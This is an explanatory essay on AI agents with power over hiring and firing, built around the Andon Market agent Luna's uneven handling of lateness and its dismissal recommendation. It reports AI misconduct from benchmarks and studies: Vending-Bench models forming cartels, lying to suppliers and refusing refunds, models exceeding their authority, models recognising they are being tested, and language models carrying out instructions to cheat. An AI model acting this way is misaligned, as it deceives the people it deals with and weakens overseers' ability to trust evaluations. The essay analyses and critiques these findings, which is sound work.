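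Luna did not improve with a newer model. According to News Anyway, an employee told Luna in July, after the firing, that they would be half an hour late, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then on Claude Fable 5, replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the event as "no issue". The delay was longer than the dismissed employee's worst recorded one, 68 minutes, but Luna took no action. However, one late morning is not comparable with the dismissed employee's 17, and nobody would dismiss a person for it.

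A lenient AI manager can harm workers, even if they welcome the leniency, because they can't tell when it will end. Luna told the employee for weeks that his lateness didn't matter, then recommended dismissal partly because of it. Prompt warnings would have been stricter but fairer, since he could have corrected the problem. Leniency that depends on what an agent happens to retrieve can also be unfair to colleagues. A worker whose late arrivals are recorded can lose a job while another who is late just as often goes unnoticed.

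Before giving an agent any role in discipline, an employer can test whether it forgets rules. The employer adds a rule to the handbook, lets the agent do ordinary work for a month, and then has a fictitious employee break the rule without anybody mentioning it. The test measures the share of breaches the agent notices unprompted. Asking the agent to recite the handbook would not test this, because the request prompts it to look up the rule, as happened at Andon Market. For the same reason, Luna's early promise to work with anyone who performed badly did not show how it would act.

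A second test should check for uneven enforcement by having several fictitious employees commit the same breach at different times and report it in different words. If one apologises at length and another writes "running late", the agent should still record both. A simple program could solve part of this problem. By comparing the time clock with the roster, it would have caught all 17 late arrivals, leaving the agent to assess the excuses. Employers would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changes, which at Andon Market happened at least once within a few months.

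### Separating new facts from leading questions

Luna's recommendation changed between the first prompt and the second. By the second prompt, Luna had new information that formal conversations had taken place, which was a good reason to consider dismissal under its handbook. It had also received a question that pointed towards dismissal, which should not have affected its recommendation. The logs can't show which of these caused the change.

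To separate them, a tester can prepare four versions of the same file. Two include earlier warnings and two don't. In each pair, one version ends with a neutral question ("What should we do?") and the other with a hint ("Is she really right for us?"). The table gives invented results for 50 runs of each version.

| Dismissals recommended in 50 runs | Neutral question | Hint at dismissal |
|---|---|---|
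| No earlier warnings | 2 | 20 |
| Earlier warnings on file | 30 | 45 |

Warnings add 28 dismissals when the question is neutral and 25 when it contains a hint, as they should under progressive discipline. The hint adds 18 dismissals for workers without warnings and 15 for those with them. The worker's conduct is the same with or without the hint, so these extra dismissals come from the wording of the question. For workers without warnings, the hint raises the dismissal rate from 4% to 40%, so a supervisor who dislikes someone could get the desired answer by hinting at it. A worker's friend in the office could do the reverse, so the test should also include a question that hints at mercy.

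In another version of the test, the supervisor would mention a written warning that doesn't exist. A trustworthy AI manager would ask to see it. As far as the quoted logs show, Luna accepted the staff member's statement about the earlier conversations without checking it, though the statement may have been true.

Andon Labs' search for a replacement suggests that a single remark can change a model's hiring advice. TechFeed reports that one applicant had several weak points, including frequent changes of job, but that the models recommended hiring in all 21 replays, treating the job changes as broad experience. After the company reminded them what the dismissed employee had done, the models recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs, although nothing about the applicant had changed. Asking for references was sensible, and one could argue that the reminder only prompted a step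 the models should have taken anyway. But the result shows that one worker's misconduct can alter how a model treats the next person.

Luna's caution did not last. It failed to reach any of the referees but still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring, as happened in 17 of 21 replays. The applicant was turned away only because Andon Labs required at least one successful reference check. This fixed condition remained effective after the reminder had stopped working. An employer could set a similar condition for dismissals, such as requiring a dated written warning in the file before the agent may recommend dismissal.

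### Unequal treatment by models and by managers

SUCCESS reports that Luna set pay $2 an hour lower for the shop's female employees than for a male hire. No other outlet has confirmed the gap, and with so few people, it might reflect experience or the order in which Luna hired them. A shop with three workers will never have enough cases for its records to reveal a bias. But it can give the AI the same personnel file many times under different names and compare the recommendations.

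Researchers have mostly used this method on hiring. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 language models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate suited the job better. He presented each pair twice, swapping the names the second time, so that the quality of the CVs could not explain the result. The models favoured the female names overall. Most also favoured whichever candidate came first in the prompt, a bias unrelated to the candidates themselves that an employer might not think to check for. This order bias would also matter in redundancies, when a manager asks a model which of several workers to let go.

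The realism of a test can change its result. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that adding details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be selective produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates, favouring Black over white candidates and female over male candidates. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably remove the gap. An employer that tests a system with a bare-bones file may therefore approve one that would treat groups differently when given the firm's real handbook and messages.

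Neither experiment concerned dismissal, and a bias in hiring decisions may not run in the same direction in firing decisions. A model that prefers female applicants could still judge a woman's lateness more harshly than a man's. The hiring studies do show that identical files can get different answers, and that an employer should not assume it knows in advance which group will be treated worse.

Human managers are not a neutral standard of comparison. *Racial Bias in the Manager-Employee Relationship* (Giuliano, Levine and Leonard, 2011) studied quits, dismissals and promotions at a large American retail firm. Because shops differ in their customers, neighbourhoods and staff, the study used changes of management at hundreds of stores to compare outcomes within the same store under managers of different races. Employees usually did better under a manager of their own race, but there were exceptions,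 particularly where non-white managers supervised white employees.

These findings weaken the argument that dismissals are fair if humans stay in charge of them. They are also the best reason to consider an AI manager, because its bias is easier to measure than a person's. Suppose that, on equivalent files, a model recommends dismissing 2% of workers from one group and 4% from another. A tester would need about 1,140 runs for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Software can easily do this, but no store manager could judge 2,280 files, and one who knew about the test would probably behave better during it.

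Being able to test an AI manager helps only if somebody runs the test and acts on the result. Otherwise, a chain that installs a biased model in 500 stores repeats the bias in all of them, whereas a prejudiced store manager affects only one.

### Reading a firm's dismissal rates

Name-swapping tests examine only the judging stage. An employer also needs to check who loses their job, because an AI manager can judge fairly from an unfair record. Suppose a retail chain has 1,000 workers in group A and 500 in group B, and dismisses 20 people from each over a year. The dismissal rate is 2% in group A and 4% in group B.

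Each group had 20 dismissals, but that was 2% of group A and 4% of group B. At group A's rate, group B would have had ten. If group membership made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance roughly 3% of the time.

The firm's lawyers might still report that it has passed the usual check. American regulators have long used a four-fifths test for hiring and other selection decisions, under which a group's success rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. If "success" means keeping one's job, the rate is 98% for group A and 96% for group B. Dividing 96 by 98 gives about 0.98, far above the required 0.8.

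The test does not detect the gap because dismissal is rare. When nearly everyone stays, the groups' retention rates are close even if their dismissal rates differ widely. For this firm to fail, group B's retention rate would have to fall below 78.4%, four-fifths of group A's 98%. The firm could dismiss 107 of group B's 500 workers, more than ten times group A's rate, and still pass. Anyone checking an AI manager should compare dismissal rates and report the number of people dismissed in each group, since a doubled rate means little if it reflects two dismissals rather than one.

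A gap doesn't prove that the AI manager discriminates. Group B might work more early shifts, or rely on a bus that often runs late. The next step is to find which stage produces the gap. Suppose all 40 dismissals were for lateness, and the system had logged repeated lateness for 100 workers in each group. In that case, it dismissed the same share of logged workers in both groups, 20%. The gap arose earlier, because the log contains 10% of group A and 20% of group B.

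The time clock can show whether group B really was late twice as often. If it was, the firm should review its rosters and consider whether the rule is reasonable for people who take the first bus. If both groups were late equally often, the system has been recording one group's lateness and overlooking the other's, much as Luna logged six late arrivals and overlooked 11. A reviewer who read the 40 files separately would miss either problem, because every file would contain accurate dates and a broken rule.

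## Weighing the objections about responsibility, reasons and respect

An AI manager could pass all these tests and still face moral objections. Critics argue that nobody properly answers for an AI's decision to fire someone, that the worker can't get reasons she could argue with, and that a machine has no standing to judge a person. Writing each objection as premises and a conclusion makes it easier to see which step a defender of AI managers has to deny.

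### Who answers for the dismissal

The objection about responsibility has four steps.

1. Someone should answer for a serious harm, by explaining why they did it and accepting the blame if they were wrong.
2. An AI cannot answer in this way, because it has no job, money or reputation of its own to lose.
3. When an AI decides on a dismissal, no human controls the decision closely enough to deserve the blame.
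4. So when an AI wrongly dismisses a worker, nobody fully answers for it.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued for premise 3 long before language-model agents existed. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. The operator is therefore responsible for an ordinary machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for one with a defect. But if a machine keeps learning while in use, neither of them can predict what it will do. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control to take responsibility.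 He thought society would have to face this gap because giving up learning machines was not realistic.

Employers can realistically give up such machines for dismissals, since a firm can let people decide whom to fire far more easily than a tower can do without lifts. Matthias also considers an obvious remedy, having an expert check each of the machine's decisions and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for a system that diagnoses lung cancer because the system was meant for places with no expert. A shop or a warehouse, however, usually has a manager who could do this checking. If a responsibility gap opens there, the employer chose to open it and had full control over that choice.

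The employer can also foresee the harm in general, even if it can't foresee each case. Suppose tests show that an AI manager recommends dismissal in 2% of cases where the worker should keep the job. An employer that lets it decide 1,000 such cases has accepted about 20 wrongful dismissals in advance, and can't claim that nobody could have predicted them. Premise 3 is therefore too strong, at least for an employer that tested the system or had the chance to.

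Defenders of AI managers usually reply that the employer stays legally liable, which is largely true in the United States. Diez notes that many proposed American rules on AI at work merely clarify that existing employment law still applies when an employer delegates a decision. In 2023, a tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle a federal agency's claim that its hiring software had automatically rejected older applicants. Suppliers may be liable too, since a court has let a rejected applicant's discrimination claim against Workday, which makes personnel software, proceed as a nationwide collective action. Both cases concern hiring, but an employer probably could not escape liability for a discriminatory dismissal by blaming its software either.

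Being liable for a decision is still different from answering for it. Matthias distinguishes two things people mean when they call someone responsible. They may mean that she can explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is a fitting target for resentment, censure or praise. A company can pay a settlement without explaining the thinking behind its decision, and without anyone inside it facing resentment or censure.

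Liability also covers only unlawful dismissals. An at-will employer that fires a cashier because of a faulty attendance log has usually broken no law. The reply is therefore weakest where employers can most easily give an AI the power to fire people. Under a just-cause rule, the employer may have to defend its reason to an outsider, so legal liability comes much closer to what premise 1 requires.

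The Andon Market case had some of this. Petersson defended the dismissal in public and admitted that his colleague had asked a leading question, which is more than many employers do. But he said so to journalists, when the employee had the best claim to hear it.

### When the nearest human takes the blame

An employer might close the gap by putting someone's name on each dismissal, but this can shift the blame onto a person who had little control over the decision. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

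One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had indeed shut off pumps that should have stayed on. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water's level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. The plant's management had also known for weeks about the blocked filter that started the accident. Another is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had switched off the car's built-in safety features, including automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

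Elish's account of when crumple zones form helps to predict where they would appear at work, although she writes about public blame rather than legal liability and none of her cases is a dismissal. She contrasts these accidents with the overdoses given by the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. The software was blamed for those overdoses, partly because the technicians could not see the fault and partly because investigators had worked on it for months before the press reported it. Operators are most likely to be blamed when a scandal breaks quickly and they could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

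That describes a reviewer with eight minutes per case and a screen showing only a score. If a wrongful dismissal reaches the newspapers, the employer can truthfully say that she approved it. The worker may well blame her too. *Blame the machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) reviews earlier experiments in which people hurt by a decision tended to blame whoever carried it out, not whoever was responsible for making it. A union should therefore be wary of an employer that answers the responsibility objection by naming a reviewer. The five-question test of human involvement also shows how much blame that reviewer could fairly bear.

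### Whether delegation makes people behave worse

A gap in responsibility would matter more if it changed how managers behave. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a setting where cheating was easy to measure. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by overstating the rolls. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing a set of example reports to train it on, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, with 801 participants, delegating was voluntary, and the results were nearly the same.

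| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing exact rules for the program | about 75% |
| By choosing training examples | about 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | about 15% |

Participants who wrote rules had to spell out the lie, but most of those who turned the dial left the lying to the program. Dismissal raises a similar worry, because people often instruct agents by giving them goals. A store manager who wants to get rid of a worker for complaining about safety would have to state that reason in a rule. If she instead tells an agent to "improve team morale", and its file is full of the worker's complaints, she may get the same result without having asked for it.

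The experiments don't show that people give machines more dishonest instructions than they give other people. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine agent, and by their own account about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. Köbis and colleagues found no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. A fourth study replaced the die with a tax on earnings that went to the Red Cross, and the gap was small, with participants intending human agents to declare 85% of the income and machine agents 83%. The chance to be vague increased cheating the most, and a manager can be vague with a human subordinate too.

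The bigger difference was in how the agents responded. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they earned more by complying. The language models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little to restrain three of the four models. The most effective measure was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's message. A personnel officer who refuses to invent a pretext for firing someone is an important safeguard, and an employer that replaces her with an AI agent may lose it without noticing.

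The four models in these studies, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well out of date, and current ones may refuse more often. An employer can test its own system by asking it to find grounds for firing a worker who has done nothing wrong. The findings about the participants are less likely to become outdated, because the programs they used in the first two studies were simple and involved no language model. But participants could earn at most 60 cents from the ten rolls, and nobody lost a job. People may be more careful when the harm is serious and the victim is identifiable, or they may be more eager to distance themselves from it.

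In 2018, Maasland and Weißmüller asked 288 people in Germany, mostly students and young professionals, to imagine being a company's chief information officer and to predict how ten employees would perform. They told some participants that employees with high scores would be promoted, and others that employees with low scores would be dismissed. Every participant could let an algorithm make the predictions instead. It was roughly as accurate as they were, with an average error of about 20 points on a 100-point scale. If people use algorithms to escape blame, they should hand over the predictions more often when the scores lead to dismissals than when they lead to promotions.

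Overall, 23% of participants chose the algorithm, and the share was only 4.4 percentage points higher for dismissals than for promotions, a difference that could easily be chance. The article's abstract mentions a tendency to delegate dismissals, but the formal test did not support that hypothesis. The study was also too small to settle the matter, as its data are consistent with a share for dismissals anywhere from about 5 points lower to about 14 points higher. Among participants who trusted the algorithm more than human judgement and had not seen it at work, 68% handed over dismissals and 48% handed over promotions, which does look like blame avoidance. However, the researchers made that comparison after the main test, on small groups.

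Letting people watch the algorithm beforehand had a much larger effect. Those who saw its mistakes in ten practice rounds were 15 percentage points less likely to use it, across dismissal and promotion decisions combined. This is mildly encouraging for the tests described earlier, since managers who have seen an AI manager's errors may be less willing to use it to avoid responsibility.

Delegation can also improve conduct. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people acted more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where members of a group each have to give up some money to prevent a loss that would hit them all. The paper also cites earlier work in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person, so the effect depends on the task. One plausible explanation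 for the improvement is that instructing an agent can mean choosing a policy before anyone is tempted or angry. An employer may get the same benefit if it fixes its grounds for dismissal before it knows whom they will affect, but probably won't if it gives an agent a goal and a list of names.

### Reasons a worker can contest

The second objection would apply even if a responsible person stood behind every decision.

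1. People under a powerful institution that they can't easily leave have a weighty interest in being able to follow its rules and correct its mistakes.
2. They can do neither unless they know the rules and how the institution applied them.
3. An employer that dismisses people on the word of an opaque AI cannot tell them this.
4. So it wrongs the people it dismisses, even when the AI happens to be right.

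Vredenburgh makes roughly this argument in *The right to explanation*. She calls the interest in the first premise informed self-advocacy. People want to have a say in the rules, plan their conduct around them, and hold decision-makers to account for errors. The shop assistant under the three-strikes rule can do all three. She can ask her employer to allow for school opening times, take an earlier bus once she has two late arrivals, and produce her text message if the count is wrong. Under the composite score she can do very little, because nobody told her that moving to quiet weekday mornings would pull her below 70.

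*The Right to Explanation* opens with IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers and used in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and its developer kept the details private, so the fired teachers found nobody who could tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher and colleague, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain. People made the final decisions, so the objection applies to a manager who signs off on an opaque score as well as to an AI that decides alone.

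The usual reply is that human managers rationalise their decisions. A boss who dislikes an employee can cite his lateness and may sincerely believe that is why she is firing him. Vredenburgh largely accepts this, since she says bureaucracies can be as opaque as algorithms and that her argument covers both. So the reply doesn't defeat the objection, and it gives workers a reason to demand better explanations from human managers too.

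An explanation may be worth little to a worker if the stated reason isn't the real one. She can refute it completely and still lose her job, because the boss will find another reason. An employer can prevent this by committing to the reasons it gave at the time and reversing the dismissal if they turn out to be false. This works whether the manager is a human or an AI.

With an AI, an outsider can go further and test whether the stated reason affected the recommendation. Suppose an agent recommends dismissal and gives lateness as the reason. A tester removes the late arrivals from the file and runs the case again. If the agent recommended dismissal in 45 of 50 runs with the late arrivals and in 40 of 50 without them, lateness was not the main reason. A human manager can't be tested this way because she can't forget the late arrivals on request. This is an advantage of AI only if the employer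 runs the test. Otherwise, a language model's account of its reasons deserves no more trust than a manager's, because the model can produce a convincing reason whether or not that reason affected the outcome.

*No right to an explanation*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation, including for specific bureaucratic decisions. A sceptic could apply this view to dismissal and argue that the worker needs a correct decision, and that if an independent panel would hear her case afresh, she could win without learning how the first decision was made.

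But a worker can't defend herself to a panel unless she knows what she is accused of. The Amazon driver who never received a specific example of what she had done wrong could not have prepared a defence for any hearing, however fair. The sceptic's argument doesn't defeat a more modest right to know the rule, the conduct that broke it and the evidence. An employer can meet that right without explaining how a model works inside, and for the shop assistant one sentence and three dates would be enough. The small burden matters because Vredenburgh counts something as a right only if the burden of protecting it is tolerable.

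Two difficulties remain. First, it is unclear whether a job counts as an institution people can't easily leave. The argument is weaker for a worker with several offers, who can walk away from a secretive employer, than for someone who would lose months of pay and so hardly has a free choice. Second, some good judgements are hard to state as rules. An experienced manager may notice that a worker is wearing customers down long before the manager could prove it, and a statistical model might detect the same pattern. Requiring checkable reasons therefore means that some bad employees will stay longer. In most jobs that seems a fair trade-off, because workers can't defend themselves against a judgement when they aren't given a reason they can check.

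### A judge who could stand in the worker's place

The objection about respect has nothing to do with errors or explanations.

1. Nobody should have the power to impose a serious loss on another person unless they could come under the same kind of judgement themselves.
2. An AI manager can never be in the position of someone who may lose her livelihood.
3. So an AI manager should not have firing power.

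Brennan-Marquez and Henderson developed this idea for criminal trials in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). A juror could one day be a defendant, which gives her verdict a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes judgement part of a society's self-rule. On their view, the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it also has robot defendants. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) that the argument would hold even if machines became demonstrably better judges by every measure of results.

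The argument is weaker for workplaces than for courts. Citizens of a democracy have a claim to govern one another as equals, but few workplaces are meant to run that way. Premise 1 would also disqualify many human bosses. The sole owner of a café, for example, can fire a barista but can't be fired herself. If the premise required only that the person deciding could suffer that kind of loss, the owner would qualify, because she could go bankrupt or end up working for someone else. But the premise would then be about whether the person deciding has some personal grasp of what she is doing to the worker, rather than about equals judging each other.

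Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, answers that role reversal is valuable because of what it achieves, and that a system with AI judges might achieve the same ends by other means. At work, one such end could be restraint, since a human manager who may be the next to be fired has a reason not to be harsh. An AI has no career to advance or grudge to settle, so it may not need this check, but it takes instructions from people who have both. In the Andon Market case, the recommendation became harsher just after a staff member asked a leading question. An employer could restore some role reversal by applying the AI's rules to everyone who can prompt it. An area manager subject to the same lateness rule as the cashiers will think harder about where to set the threshold.

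Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. Luna's repeated forgiveness of lateness does not show otherwise. Mercy means seeing that someone deserves a penalty and deciding to spare them, and Luna's relaxed replies to late employees gave no sign that it had noticed a breach. An agent could no doubt follow an instruction to recognise breaches and sometimes waive the penalty. Whether that would be mercy depends on whether one defines mercy by who gives it or by what the worker receives, which is what mainly matters to the assistant whose rent is due.

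Even on the stricter definition, the argument doesn't support a ban, because mercy requires only that a person can spare the worker, not that a person decides every case. An AI that proposes dismissals to a human who can refuse them still allows for mercy, provided the human has enough time to consider sparing the worker.

The strongest counterargument is that a consistent machine treats workers with more respect than a biased boss does. A prejudiced manager could in theory be in the worker's position, but that doesn't stop her from treating the worker worse. The retail study described earlier, in which employees usually did better under managers of their own race, suggests that shared vulnerability isn't enough to produce equal treatment. Treating like cases alike is also a form of respect, and a worker who has suffered from favouritism may value it more than having a human make the decision.

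This defence requires the machine to be consistent, and Luna was not. A simple program that counts clock-ins would be consistent, but it can't ask about the school. At present, the arguments from consistency and from listening support different kinds of software. An agent that could reliably be consistent and listen would be a serious rival to most human managers, and employers can test for both abilities.

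In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined such a right mainly as a claim against the state and doubted that the several possible justifications he considered supported a general right. He thought people would do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system whose design and testing protect accuracy, fairness and privacy. Huq's doubts apply well to a warehouse that fires people for missing a quota, since a tired supervisor reading the same figures adds little. They are less convincing when a dismissal depends on an excuse or on one colleague's word against another's, because nobody yet has a good measure of the machine's accuracy in such cases.

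### The case for AI agents in layoffs

All three objections treat the AI as something workers need protection from, but Josh Bersin, an analyst of the human-resources industry, thinks an AI could help workers when jobs disappear. In *Why Being "Laid Off" By An AI Agent Could Be A Good Thing*, he describes "talent redeployment agents", which find new work for people whose current jobs are ending. He doesn't defend software that picks people on the basis of financial results and fires them by email, though he concedes that this could happen. He argues that the ties between workers and employers have loosened, and that only AI makes it possible to move staff around as dynamically as this requires.

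The idea has appeal. Suppose a company closes a department of 100 people while it has 300 vacancies elsewhere. A personnel office could not consider all 30,000 possible matches, so managers tend to place the people they know. An agent could go through every match overnight and find, for example, that a billing clerk once trained as a translator. If it found posts for 40 people where managers would have found 15, it would spare 25 people a job loss. For long-serving staff, that could be worth more than a year's pay each.

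Bersin has a commercial interest in the idea. The article invites companies to contact his firm about its research on such agents, and it advertises Galileo, an AI agent for personnel departments. His written summary gives no figures for how many workers a redeployment agent has placed. He may still be right, but an employer should ask for those figures before relying on the promise.

The larger weakness is that redeployment doesn't require firing power. An agent can search for vacancies and offer them to people while managers decide whether to cut any jobs. In another article, Bersin goes further and argues that agents should be able to fire people and that the results will probably be good. The benefits of redeployment don't support that conclusion.

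Even so, his optimistic case helps show what better technology would change. If the agent matched people to jobs almost perfectly and also decided which 60 of the 100 must leave, fewer people would lose their jobs by mistake. If it could also show each person the vacancies it considered, the skills each one required and the evidence it used, the objection about reasons would largely be answered. A perfectly accurate agent that explained nothing would still leave people as unable to plan or protest as the teachers in Washington were.

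Technical progress would remove only part of the objection about responsibility. Better models might refuse improper instructions at least as often as people do. But managers would still be tempted to give vague instructions, and a more reliable agent could increase that temptation, because "the system recommended it" becomes a better excuse as the system's record improves. A person who has real control over the decision and answers to the worker would close this gap in responsibility, and an employer can provide one today, whatever software it uses.

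The objection about role reversal would not weaken, because Brennan-Marquez and Henderson designed it to hold even against a perfect machine. Anyone convinced by it should oppose AI firing power permanently, or at least until an AI has a livelihood to lose. Those who think it demands too much of a café or a warehouse can still accept the part about mercy and insist that a person be able to spare the worker.

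## Weighing the objection about power and the future it could lead to

An AI manager could have too much power over the people under it even if it never fired anyone by mistake and always gave full reasons. Lukas Petersson raised this worry himself after the dismissal at Andon Market. The Star quotes him as saying that models are increasingly trained "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that letting such models fire people might lead to "a future humans don't want to live in".

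His warning is about later models and many more workplaces, not Luna. According to News Anyway, he also said the experiment had not shown the AI to be more ruthless than a human boss. The warning depends on four premises.

1. AI models will pursue their goals harder, at people's expense if necessary.
2. The power to fire makes an AI manager's orders binding.
3. Competition will push employers to give AI managers that power.
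4. People will find it hard to take the power back.

The first two are close to what Petersson said. The other two explain how a problem in one shop could eventually affect everyone.

### How models behave in Vending-Bench

Most of the evidence on ruthlessness comes from a test run by Petersson's own company, Andon Labs. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and responds to refund requests. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model misses that payment for more than ten days in a row. In the prompt, Andon Labs tells the model to maximise profit and that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but each gets its own score.

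Some models made good profits through misconduct. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied it. Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the model raised its Kit Kat price by 75% when a rival ran short, and attributes such conduct to an instruction to do whatever it takes.

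Later Claude models behaved better, then worse again. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and stopped using the other tactics, such as lying about refunds. It also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

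Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) updates the comparison to September 2026. The balances are averages for models running a vending machine alone, while the collusion took place in the Arena.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
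| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices, which is hard to explain as a memory error.

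The results support part of the first premise, since several current models will deceive a trading partner if making money is their only goal. But models are not becoming steadily more ruthless. The highest earner never lied, and Opus 5.5 stayed out of the cartels that its predecessor had joined. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar improvement in a test of whether models exceed their authority when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI was testing its own product, with a test it built after an embarrassing incident, so the result needs outside confirmation. Still, it counts against the idea that each new model must be more ruthless than the last.

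### Why a profit contest is weak evidence about managing staff

The vending machine test involves no employees, only simulated suppliers, customers and rivals. A model that would invent a price quote to save 30 cents on a can of cola might never invent a reason to fire a cashier. The prompt also measures success by one number, whereas a shop's owner normally wants profit without lawsuits, resignations or bad press. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautions that the simulation doesn't prove the model would act the same way in a live business.

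The models may also detect that the business isn't real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished twelfth. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review of OpenAI's safety documentation, thezvi says that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being evaluated and that its successor showed more signs of it.

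This awareness could make a model behave worse than it would in a real shop, by cheating customers it thinks are fictional, or better, because it expects examiners to read its emails. Both Astra's clean record and Opus 5's cartels could therefore be misleading.

AI agents running real shops have mostly shown the opposite fault, being too lenient. Luna was also instructed to turn a profit, yet it was lenient about lateness. It was running on Fable 5, the model involved in the cartels, when it excused the 91-minute delay, and on Opus 4.8, one of the better-behaved Claude models in Vending-Bench, when it recommended the dismissal. Using Vending-Bench to predict which model would be harder on staff would have given the wrong answer here, though two cases prove little. Older agents were lenient too. Anthropic reports that employees at its San Francisco office talked an earlier Claude shopkeeper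 into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and Futurism describes an agent at the Wall Street Journal that ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

A more relevant test would put the model in charge of staff. Suppose a simulated cashier needs Sundays off for medical treatment, and replacing her would add $3,000 to the year's profit. The tester runs the case 50 times with a prompt that mentions only the bank balance, and 50 times with one that also mentions the employer's duties to its workers. If the model fires her 30 times under the first prompt and twice under the second, most of the ruthlessness comes from the prompt, which the employer can change. If it fires her about 30 times under both, adding the duties hasn't solved the problem. Until someone runs tests like this, the claim that AI managers will become ruthless towards workers remains a conjecture.

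### The power a lenient manager still has

The power to fire adds a threat to every other instruction an AI manager gives, so the second premise doesn't depend on how models behave. If the AI can set rosters but can't fire anyone, a cashier who objects to a Sunday shift can refuse it and argue with a person later. If the AI can fire her, she might lose her job for refusing, so she will probably come in, even if the AI has never fired anybody.

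The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known account of what is wrong with living under such a threat. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that one person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, without having to take their interests and opinions into account. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never gives a harsh order, the slave has to stay in his favour, because the kindness can end whenever the master likes.

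Luna was rather like the kind master while it excused the employee's lateness. On Pettit's account, this leniency did not make him any freer, because nothing obliged Luna or the people behind it to keep excusing him. So the objection about power holds even if Petersson is wrong about ruthlessness and AI managers are gentle.

Elizabeth Anderson applied a similar idea to ordinary firms in *Private Government* (2017). She says government exists wherever some people can give others orders backed by sanctions, and it is private when the people under it have no standing to ask how it uses its authority. By that definition, many American workplaces are private governments, since at-will employers can fire people even for what they do outside work. Her main remedy is to give workers a voice in how the firm governs them, alongside legal rights and the freedom to leave. The economist Tyler Cowen replied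 in the same book that she underrated the competition for workers, which gives employers a reason to treat them well.

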